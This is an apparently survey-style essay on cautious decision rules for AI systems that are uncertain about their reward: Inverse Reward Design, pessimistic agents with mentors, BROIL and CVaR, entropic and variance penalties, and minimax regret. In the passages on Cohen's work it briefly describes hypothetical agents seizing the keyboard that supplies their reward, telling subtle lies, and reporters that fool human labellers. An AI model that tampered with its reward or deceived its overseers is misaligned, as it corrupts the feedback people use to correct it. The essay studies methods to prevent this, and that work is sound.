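To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a route by its features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and a reward function by its weights w on those features. The reward for a route is w · φ, the sum of each feature times its weight. They assume that the designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true weights, in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for the true weights:

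P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average features of the routes that the written reward produces in training, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Because of this term, weights gain support only if the written reward scores higher under them than the alternatives would have, so weights that make every route look excellent don't appear well supported for that reason alone.

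Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each alternative reward. One approximation uses a random sample of alternatives. Another replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over routes, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the route β times and inferring her reward from those demonstrations.

In the lava case, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and for every other reward she could have written, so weights of −10 and +10 on lava keep their starting odds. If those odds were even, the average weight is 0, and a robot that maximises the average reward ignores lava, as the literal robot does. Armstrong found the same problem with symmetrical errors. A robot that plans for the worst case treats each lava square as a loss of 10 and goes round it.

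### One minimum for the route or one for each step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the posterior and plan using the lowest score that any of them gives. They can take this minimum once for the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose the robot meets two unfamiliar terrains, lava and ice. One set of sampled weights scores lava at −10 and ice at 4, and another scores lava at 4 and ice at −10. A route across one square of each scores −6 under both sets, so the whole-route minimum is −6. The minimum at each step is −10, for a total of −20. If a detour scores −8 by either method, the robot takes it only under the second.

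The stepwise method is more pessimistic than any single hypothesis in the sample, which can be an advantage when the sample is small. If lava and ice are both terrible, the whole-route method needs a single set of weights that gets both right, while the stepwise method can use one set that is right about lava and another that is right about ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is why the stepwise method was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Worst-case planning was also sensitive to the choice of each reward's zero point.

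The main experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, with the rest again mostly dirt. There were four conditions:

- In the first, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer had never considered the weight on lava.
- In the second, two sensors agreed about every square in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second.
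- In the third, the robot had no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each square whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The fourth used the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. In the second condition, they went to the target that both sensors recognised. In the third, they also avoided lava, although nothing in their input was labelled as lava. The fourth condition was much harder for every method, because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

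These experiments support the combination of an inferred posterior and worst-case planning more than the worst-case rule alone. No robot in the main comparison combined the inferred posterior with averaging, so the results don't separate the effects of wider beliefs and cautious planning. The experiments measured only the share of runs that entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the planner also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to use the posterior to ask the designer questions.

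The method's worst-case guarantee also holds only if at least one candidate is close to what Alice wants. All the candidates are weighted sums of features, and if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum would be close.

### Pessimism about the world as well as the reward

A system with an accurate model of what people want can still cause a disaster if it wrongly predicts the effects of its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case rule to errors about effects as well as errors about values. Its candidates are world models, which predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. Two world models may predict the same events and differ only in the reward, as V1 and V3 do, or they may predict different events.

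The agent starts with a probability for each world model and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold β (a different quantity from the β in Inverse Reward Design). It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set:

maximise over π: min over ν in the top set of V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected reward from following policy π if world model ν is true, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to between 0 and 1. In the running example, a β of 0.95 includes all three value models, because V1 and V2 together reach only 0.9, and the agent picks C. At 0.85, V1 and V2 are enough, and it picks A. The threshold makes the cutoff for including models explicit, but the agent's choice still changes abruptly there.

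A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it might never find out that a harmless action is harmless. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

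Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Each time the mentor acts, the agent gets evidence about the results of acting that way. World models that predict those results badly lose probability until they leave the top set, and the predictions of the remaining models become accurate. The worst-case value of behaving like the mentor is then close to its real value, and the agent only chooses a policy that looks at least as good.

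The proof assumes that the candidate world models include the true world and that the candidate mentor models include the mentor's true policy. It also assumes that the rewards people actually give stay above some fixed positive amount. Otherwise, the agent could keep deferring to the mentor because no policy has a positive guarantee. The result sets no time limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can bound the agent's losses in such general environments, because one wrong move may be irreversible.

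### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, within a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise,

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world model. The constant c comes from an imaginary twin of that model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It equals the twin's initial probability divided by w.

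The proof depends on the twin. Until E happens, the twin fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth does, so it always stays in the top set if β is high enough. Any policy that causes E immediately therefore has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

Designers don't have to define the catastrophe they fear, as long as the set of world models includes every model that can run within certain limits of time and memory, and the catastrophe can be recognised within related limits. In a forum post about the paper, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives the example of an event in which everyone is probably about to be dead. Delayed harm can count too, because taking an action that will probably lead to a catastrophe later is itself an immediate event, though recognising it may take more computation.

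The theorem can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world model starts with a probability of 0.01 and its twin is a thousand times less likely. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because the true model would gain probability before the agent took over. If it reached 0.9, a β of 0.999955 would be enough for the same guarantee. More complicated events have less probable twins and need a higher β.

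The same argument applies to welcome events, because every unprecedented event has a twin of this kind. A β high enough to rule out a complicated catastrophe also rules out simpler new events, including the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor brings them about. A commenter on Cohen's post remarked that even extreme circumstances could not lead this agent to take extreme action.

Still, the agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these. However, they mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which learning for the worst case at every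 step did more harm than good.

Their informal discussion of tampering is closer to the choice between value models. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward into a computer. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and another is that it depends on which keys somebody presses. Both fit the record equally well, but under the second the agent would gain by seizing the keyboard. If both are in the top set, that plan's worst-case value is low because its value is low under the first hypothesis, so the agent prefers actions that score well under both. Cohen thinks this would take far less pessimism than the theorem requires, because only one ordinary hypothesis has to remain in the set, whereas the theorem needs a very improbable twin.

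Nobody could run this agent as described except with very simple sets of world models. Cohen acknowledges in his post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human, and that approximations might invalidate the safety results.

### Training against an adversary

In the same post, Cohen suggested an approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple world model that explains past observations but makes the agent's plan go badly. He develops this idea in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, where the adversary learns a world model from the agent's experience. The adversary makes the agent's rewards in this model as low as possible while keeping its predictions almost as accurate as those of the best model available. The agent trains inside the world model and then acts in the real world, which provides more data. Loosening the accuracy requirement makes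 the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen uses this design to argue that the agent would not lie. People provide training data in which lies always receive the lowest possible reward. The most likely explanation may be that the agent loses reward only for lies that people can detect, but a model in which every lie is punished also fits the data, and the adversary can choose it. During training, the agent can try subtle lies that no human has ever encountered, and it finds that these are punished too. The same argument applies to tampering with the feedback.

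Cohen makes a parallel argument about eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. In this problem, an AI guards a diamond, and people use videos they have labelled to train a second system, a reporter, to say whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to pass on what the AI knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would think. Both kinds match the labels, but a clever thief could fool the second. Cohen proposes training several different reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works if at least one reporter passes on what the AI knows, which corresponds to the condition that the true value model is in the set.

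The cutoff matters as much here as in the running example. Suppose the best world model has a prediction error of 1.00 and the adversary may choose any model with an error up to 1.05. If the simplest model that punishes every lie has an error of 1.04, the agent learns not to lie. If its error is 1.06, the adversary can't use it, and the argument doesn't rule out lying. Cohen's argument leaves open the empirical question of whether real training would find such a model and which side of the cutoff it would fall on.

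Cohen admits that if the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, the agent can't act. More data on safe actions would help, as the mentor theorem suggests. He also proposes limiting the pessimism to chosen questions. The agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary probabilities for whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Alternatively, designers could find ways to make the dangerous hypotheses more complicated than the correct one, so that less pessimism would be enough. If the agent were still too timid, Cohen would regard that as a graceful failure. That is reasonable where doing nothing is safe, as in the running example, but less so for a system that people rely on to act.

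## The case for limited caution between the average and the worst case

How cautious a system should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) compare a self-driving car that meets an unknown object in the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot can carry on because cleaning the wrong patch does little harm. Averaging is too risky for the car, but the worst-case rule is too cautious for the robot and could even stop the car from ever merging onto a busy highway. Brown and colleagues therefore treat caution as a setting that designers adjust to the task.

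In the running example, B suits someone who wants moderate caution. Its average is only 1.1 below A's, and it loses 4 under V3, where A loses 20. But averaging picks A, and the worst-case rule picks C. Under conditional value at risk, the variance penalty or the entropic rule, increasing the caution setting moves the choice from A to B and then to C.

### Averaging over the worst share of the probability

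Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average score over a chosen share of the probability, counting the lowest scores first. For B, the worst 40% consists of V3's 10% and V2's 30%, so the CVaR is (0.1 × (−4) + 0.3 × 5) / 0.4 = 2.75. The worst 20% consists of V3's 10% and a third of V2's 30%, so the CVaR is (0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = 0.5.

| Action | Average | CVaR, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 20% | Lowest score |
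|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 1.0 | −6.0 | −20 |
| B | 5.3 | 2.75 | 0.5 | −4 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks B for any share between about 27% and 63%, A for a larger share, and C for a smaller one. At a share of 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. At 10% or less, V3 fills the whole share, so CVaR is the worst case.

CVaR responds to new evidence more smoothly than the worst-case rule. When one more choice by the person lowers V3's probability from 10% to 4.4%, a worst-case rule with a 5% cutoff jumps from C to A. CVaR over the worst 20% moves from C to B, which now scores 3.0 against 1.8 for both A and C.

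Value at risk, an older measure, is the score at the edge of the worst share instead of the average within it. At 20% it is 8 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. A therefore ranks first, and would do so whether V3 scored it at −20 or −2,000. Brown and colleagues reject the measure because it ignores such rare catastrophes and because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

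### A linear programme for cautious imitation

Brown and colleagues built CVaR into a method called BROIL, for systems that infer rewards from demonstrations. It starts from a posterior over rewards and looks for the policy that maximises

w × average return + (1 − w) × CVaR of return

The return is the policy's total reward, with later rewards discounted. The weight w runs from 0 (CVaR only) to 1 (average only). In the running example, an even mix of the average and CVaR over the worst 20% gives scores of 0.2 for A, 2.9 for B and 1.7 for C. B scores highest for any w between 0.23 and 0.86.

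CVaR looks awkward to maximise, since the hypotheses that count as the worst depend on the policy. A standard formula avoids having to sort them. For a worst share s,

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/s) × average of max(0, σ − return)]

For B with s = 0.4 and σ = 5, only V3 falls short of σ. It does so by 9, so the average shortfall is 0.9 and the result is 5 − 0.9/0.4 = 2.75, as before. No other σ gives a higher result.

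BROIL describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return under any reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. Each shortfall needs two linear constraints, which keep it at or above 0 and at or above σ minus the return. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

The first experiment concerned a factory that can either replace machine parts or leave them alone. Replacing parts is expensive. Leaving them alone costs less on average but carries a small chance of a very large cost, which grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible rewards and used the worst 1%, so CVaR was the average over the 20 worst samples. The averaging policy never replaced anything. With w at 0, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes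 replaced them in machines at the two middle stages of ageing. Intermediate settings gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

In the second experiment, a demonstrator walked to an exit across white cells and avoided red ones, but never showed what to do in the top right of the grid. The averaging policy took a shortcut from there through red cells. At w = 0, a version of BROIL that measured return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells altogether, while a version that used plain return still crossed one. Some of the worst hypotheses penalized white cells too, so a long detour was also risky. Greater caution therefore doesn't always mean avoiding the unfamiliar, and the result depends on what the designers count as a loss.

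BROIL outperformed both a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one on average return and on CVaR. The comparison was biased towards BROIL, because the other two methods are also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which makes their policies wander. Brown and colleagues also scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the experiment confirms that the optimisation works but not that the posterior was right. They state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

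### Training cautious policies by trial and error

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by using policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning that makes successful actions more likely. At each step, the algorithm runs the current policy, scores the results under every reward hypothesis, and gives the hypotheses that make up the worst share extra weight in the next update. If V3 alone makes up the worst 10% and w is 0.5, V3's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while V1's falls to 0.3 and V2's to 0.15. The algorithm requires extra scoring but no extra runs in the environment.

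Three tests started from a known distribution over rewards. In one, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey ground, which was worth 5 on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot cut straight across the grey ground at high values of w and went almost entirely around it at low values. However, the policy trained at w = 0 did worse on both CVaR and average return than the one trained at w = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, probably caused by hypotheses switching abruptly in and out of the worst share.

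These three tests provide little evidence about CVaR itself, because in each one CVaR equals the lowest score, so the robot was blending the average with the worst case. The grey-ground test used the worst 4%, which lies entirely within the 5% hypothesis. The other two used the worst 5% of seven equally likely rewards and the worst 10% where one hypothesis had a probability of 10%.

The more useful tests inferred a posterior from a few human preferences between demonstrations. Their baselines included Bayesian REX, which maximises the average reward under the same posterior. This comparison separates the effect of caution from the effect of wider beliefs, which the Lavaland experiments did not do. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect rubbish and stay off grey ground at the edges. The cautious policy collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps on grey ground, while the averaging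 policy collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. The average reward was about as high for standing on white ground as for picking up rubbish, so the averaging policy gained little by collecting it. Under some hypotheses white ground carried a penalty, and the cautious policy had to collect rubbish to do well under those too.

In a robot-arm task, the cautious policy spent 1.7 steps in a region of unknown value, compared with 13.5 for the averaging policy, and the two spent about the same time at the target. In the Atari game Boxing, the cautious policy scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7. But for TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of w they tried, an advantage the other methods did not have. The Boxing and robot-arm results also come from only three training runs each.

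### Subtracting the variance

A simpler rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 78.24 for A, 10.41 for B and 0.09 for C.

| Action | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | −1.4 | −32.7 |
| B | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

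Coste and colleagues used this rule with ensembles of reward models, where it needs only the members' scores. A variant from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily where the reward estimate is less certain.

Unlike CVaR, the variance penalty penalizes unusually high scores as well as low ones. Suppose a fifth action scores 20, 2 and 1. It is at least as good as C under every value model and much better under the most probable one. But its variance is 80, so at λ = 0.5 it scores −27.3, far below C and even below doing nothing. The penalty also depends on the units. Doubling every score leaves CVaR's choices unchanged, but it doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the variance penalty's choices the same.

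### An adversary who pays to distort the posterior

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, set out to explain the average, the worst case and the variance penalty as versions of a single rule. They imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior p with another distribution q to make an action look as bad as possible. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between q and p, so the action's effective reward is

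min over q of [average of r under q + β × KL(q ‖ p)]

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the adversary's best choice. Each value model's probability is multiplied by e^(−r/β), and the results are rescaled by their sum, Z = E[e^(−r/β)]. Low scores therefore gain probability. For this q, the logarithm of q/p is −r/β − log Z, so the payment β × KL equals minus the average of r under q, minus β log Z. The two averages cancel and leave

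effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

This is the entropic rule, named after the entropic risk measure in finance. For A at β = 10, the adversary raises V3's probability from 0.1 to 0.68, which lowers the average score to −10.5. Adding the penalty of 9.6 for this distortion gives an effective reward of −0.9.

When β is very large, the penalty for moving q away from p keeps q at p, and the rule becomes the average. As β approaches zero, that penalty vanishes, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the rule becomes the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)), so the effective reward is exactly mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

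| Action | β = 100, exact | β = 100, normal formula | β = 10, exact | β = 10, normal formula | β = 1, exact | β = 1, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.98 | 6.01 | −0.90 | 2.49 | −17.7 | −32.7 |
| B | 5.25 | 5.25 | 4.63 | 4.78 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact rule picks A at β = 100, B at β = 10 and C at β = 1. At β = 1, A's value is close to −20 + ln 10, because the adversary moves nearly all the probability to V3 at a penalty of ln 10, about 2.3. If V3's probability fell to 0.001, A's value would rise to about −13.1. A value model therefore loses influence gradually as its probability falls, so designers do not need a cutoff to exclude unlikely models.

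Javed and colleagues had already applied the formula to reward hypotheses in 2021, because it avoids CVaR's abrupt changes, and found results similar to CVaR's. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the same derivation from an adversary in *DARC*, three months before Hahami and colleagues. *A Unifying Lens* contributes a connection between the rules that people already used with reward-model ensembles, and reports no experiments.

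### Where the unification breaks down

The average and the worst case are limits of the entropic rule, but the variance penalty matches the rule only when scores are normally distributed. The scores in the example are far from normal. At β = 1, the variance-penalized score for A is −32.7, which no weighting of the three value models could produce, because none of them scores A below −20. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in a hypothetical ensemble of ten reward models, where eight rate a response highly and two flag it.

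The normal formula can also be not cautious enough, even at the moderate settings where limited caution is supposed to help most. At β = 10, it gives A a value of 2.49 instead of the exact −0.90, because the variance does not reflect that A's spread comes from one very bad score. For β between about 31 and 38, the formula picks A, while the exact rule picks B.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because more detailed features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than its mean and variance. But five members give a poor estimate of the variance. By their calculation, the typical error is √(2/(5 − 1)), or about 71% of the true variance, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Worse, there is a 59% chance that five value models drawn at random from the example's posterior would not include V3. A's scores would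 then all be 8 or 10, and neither formula would show any danger. The exact formula at least never falls below the lowest score in the ensemble, though at small β one stray low score can dominate it. For distributions with very long tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR instead.

Hahami and colleagues also set the adversary's β equal to τ, the penalty per unit of divergence from the reference policy. This would fix λ at 1/(2τ). However, τ controls how far behaviour may move, while β controls how much the designers distrust the posterior. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not be equal and say they tied them for simplicity. Developers have used τ values of both 0.04 and 0.001, which would make λ 12.5 and 500 respectively. In the running example, the first value leads to choosing C. The second leads to doing nothing, because even C's small variance then takes 45 points off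 its score. Lowering τ to let the policy move further from the reference would therefore also make the system more pessimistic. Someone might want that, but the derivation does not require it.

### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula from Bayesian inference, and it has the opposite sign:

effective reward = β log E[e^(r/β)]

The derivation treats choosing a response as inference. It shifts the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, then introduces an imaginary event, that the response is optimal, with probability e^(r/β). With the reference policy as the prior, conditioning on this event produces the same policy as maximising reward with a KL penalty, provided the reward is known.

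When the reward is uncertain, the derivation averages the probability of being optimal over the posterior. The exponential curve gets steeper as r rises, so a chance of a high reward adds more than an equal chance of a low reward takes away. At β = 10, A's effective reward is 8.4, which is 2 above its average. In effect, the calculation assumes that the response turned out well and updates the probability of each value model on that assumption. A good outcome is unlikely under V3, so V3's probability drops from 10% to 0.6%, even though there is no evidence against it.

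This bonus comes from treating e^(r/β) as the probability of a success that has already happened, and is not a general feature of Bayesian reasoning. A system that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty uses the plain mean, so uncertainty neither helps nor hurts an action. The two derivations lead to similar formulas, but for a system that might exploit errors in its reward model, the sign of uncertainty's effect matters more than that similarity.

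### Whether limited caution is still averaging

The entropic rule need not break the independence axiom, as defenders of averaging say cautious rules do. It ranks actions in the same order as the average of −e^(−r/β), so it is equivalent to averaging scores after transforming them so that each further loss counts more than the last. As Zou and colleagues note, this is expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion, a standard model in economics. CVaR and the variance penalty can't be written as expected utility.

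The order of the steps matters, however. Javed and colleagues first average over what might happen under each reward, then apply the entropic rule across rewards. In the earlier coin-toss example, the coin may replace the system's pick with an action that scores 0, 0 and 30. At β = 1, this order values picking A at 4.6 and picking C at 1.1, although C beats A without the coin. Applying the entropic rule's exponential function to the score of each final outcome before any averaging removes the reversal.

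The bend still needs a justification. If the scores already measure how much is at stake, bending them counts the severity of a loss twice. If the scores come from comparisons, they probably do not measure the stakes, so the bend is a guess about the stakes, and feedback cannot reveal a correct value for β.

### Soft minimums in practice

Rules that range from the average to the minimum are also called soft versions of maximin. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines one for tasks with several objectives. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue in a 2021 workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, that a strict minimum leads to paralysis as objectives multiply. With dozens of objectives, nearly every action looks bad on at least one, so the rule favors doing nothing. They prefer a rule that passes each positive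 score through a logarithm and each negative score through a steep exponential, then adds the results. In four small grid worlds, with rewards rescaled in nine ways, no rule was clearly best, and differences after training were very small.

Zou and colleagues used the entropic rule to choose among a language model's responses, substituting disagreement between human raters for uncertainty about one person's values. Other raters then judged the chosen responses. The average rating was 7.84, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest mean rating, and the average over the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.36. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, that worst-case figure rose from 6.10 to 7.43. Caution would normally be expected to lower the average rating. One likely reason it rose instead is that a mean from a few raters is less reliable when they disagree,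 and picking the highest mean favours responses that were overrated by chance. If so, part of the benefit comes from better estimates, which a defender of averaging would also want.

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) give the most direct comparison of the rules in language-model training. They trained models to answer medical questions, had an AI judge mark the answers on 5 to 17 criteria, and combined the marks using the average, the minimum, a variance penalty or a soft minimum with the entropic formula. The results bear only indirectly on uncertainty about values, because the criteria are separate goals that all count at once, whereas at most one value model in the example is correct. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

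| Rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.157 |
| Variance penalty | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum was the only one of the four methods that performed well at every model size. The gaps between methods were much smaller when Montero and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run, so the soft minimum's main advantage was that it deteriorated less late in training. At 7 billion parameters, a judge that gave a single overall score did about as well as the soft minimum, with a result of 0.160.

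Montero and colleagues also tested the effect of an unreliable criterion by replacing one criterion's marks with coin flips. The minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, since random marks are often the lowest, while the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. This supports using a softer rule than the minimum when a low score may be a mistake, although the noise had no detectable effect on benchmark performance under either rule.

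Choosing the degree of caution was difficult. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, raising the soft minimum's risk coefficient (1/β in the entropic formula) from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final HealthBench score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues picked the first schedule based on its results on HealthBench itself, and it averaged 0.152 over five new runs.

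## The case for minimising regret

The worst-case rule uses only each option's lowest score, so a value model that rates every option badly can determine the choice even if it barely distinguishes between them. If V3 in the running example instead scored A at −50.2, B at −50.1, C at −50 and doing nothing at −50.1, the worst-case rule would pick C, which would be 0.2 better than A if V3 were correct and 8 worse if V1 were. Shifting each model's scores so that doing nothing scores zero, as Taylor proposed, doesn't help, because C still has the highest minimum, at 0.1.

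*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in planning power networks and other infrastructure. A scenario in which every plan is expensive can determine which plan is chosen, even though the choice makes almost no difference in that scenario. Planners often minimise regret instead.

### Measuring each action against the best alternative

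An action's regret under a value model is the difference between its score and the best available action's score. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret across the value models is smallest. In the original running example, the best scores are 10 under V1, 8 under V2 and 1 under V3.

| Action | Regret under V1 | Regret under V2 | Regret under V3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
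| A | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| D (do nothing) | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10 |

The rule picks B, whereas averaging picked A and the worst-case rule picked C. A system that may choose at random can lower its largest expected regret slightly, to 4, by picking B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. If the gloomy model replaces V3, A's largest regret is only 0.2, so the rule picks A.

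The rule differs from averaging only because it uses each action's maximum regret. The posterior-weighted average regrets are 2.1 for A, 3.2 for B, 6.6 for C and 8.5 for doing nothing. Each is 8.5 minus the action's average score, so minimising average regret always selects the same action as maximising average score.

Minimising regret also requires less information than the worst-case rule. Adding 100 to all of V3's scores leaves every regret unchanged, so designers don't have to set a zero point. The models still need a common scale, since doubling V3's scores doubles its regrets.

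Anderson and Zachary tested both rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Averaging, which is optimal by this measure, would give 0.325, so minimax regret closed about four fifths of the gap between the worst-case rule and averaging without using the probabilities.

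If one of the three value models is correct, B scores within 5 of the best action. This limits missed opportunity rather than harm. Under V3, B scores −4, which is worse than doing nothing. The rule also counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss, so an optimistic value model can determine the choice, just as a pessimistic one does under the worst-case rule. If V1 scored A above 28 instead of at 10, B's regret would exceed 21 and the rule would pick A, even though A could score −20. This is a drawback for anyone who wants caution mainly to prevent disasters.

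Minimax regret ignores probabilities once designers have decided which models to include, so it has the same abrupt cutoff as the worst-case rule. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) softens the cutoff by multiplying each model's regrets by a weight. The most credible model has a weight of 1, and the weights change with the evidence much as probabilities do. If the weights come from the posterior, they are 1 for V1, 0.5 for V2 and one sixth for V3. The largest weighted regrets are then 3.5 for A, 3 for B and 8 for C. B is still the best option, but A overtakes it once V3's weight falls below one seventh. As the evidence comes to favour a single model, the rule converges on averaging.

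### Regret over a range of rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) applies minimax regret to systems that act over many steps. It uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. The exact rewards are unknown, but they lie in a feasible set R. This set can come from bounds that a person gives, from answers to questions or from observed behaviour.

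As in BROIL, a policy f is a list of action frequencies, and its total reward under r is r · f. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages:

regret of f under r = max over policies g of (r · g − r · f)

maximum regret of f = max over r in R of the regret of f under r

minimax regret = min over f of the maximum regret of f

In the second stage, a hypothetical adversary sees the policy and picks the reward under which it falls furthest behind the best alternative. For B in the running example, the adversary picks V3, under which the best alternative is C. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in R.

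The adversary must use one reward for the whole task. Regan and Boutilier judged that letting it pick a new reward at each step, as the stepwise planner did in Lavaland, would give it too much power. Their algorithm starts with a few possible moves by the adversary and finds the best policy against them. It then finds the adversary's strongest reply to that policy, adds it to the list, and repeats until no reply causes more regret than the moves already listed.

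### Letting regret choose the next question

This calculation also shows which missing information matters. Regan and Boutilier's system asks a person whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b, the midpoint of the range still possible, so either answer halves the range.

One way to choose the question is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The preferred method first multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes the corresponding action. Suppose one reward lies between 0 and 10, but both policies take its action only 0.1 times on average. Another reward lies between 0 and 4, and one of the policies takes its action three times. The products are 1 and 12, so the system asks whether the second reward is at least 2.

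Regan and Boutilier tested regret minimisation on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policies were nearly optimal after fewer than 50. Most of the uncertainty remained, with the ranges of possible rewards still at 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Policies chosen by the worst-case rule fell much further short of the true optimum than those chosen to minimise regret. After the first few questions, the regret method also achieved better worst-case scores than methods that optimised those scores, because its questions were more useful.

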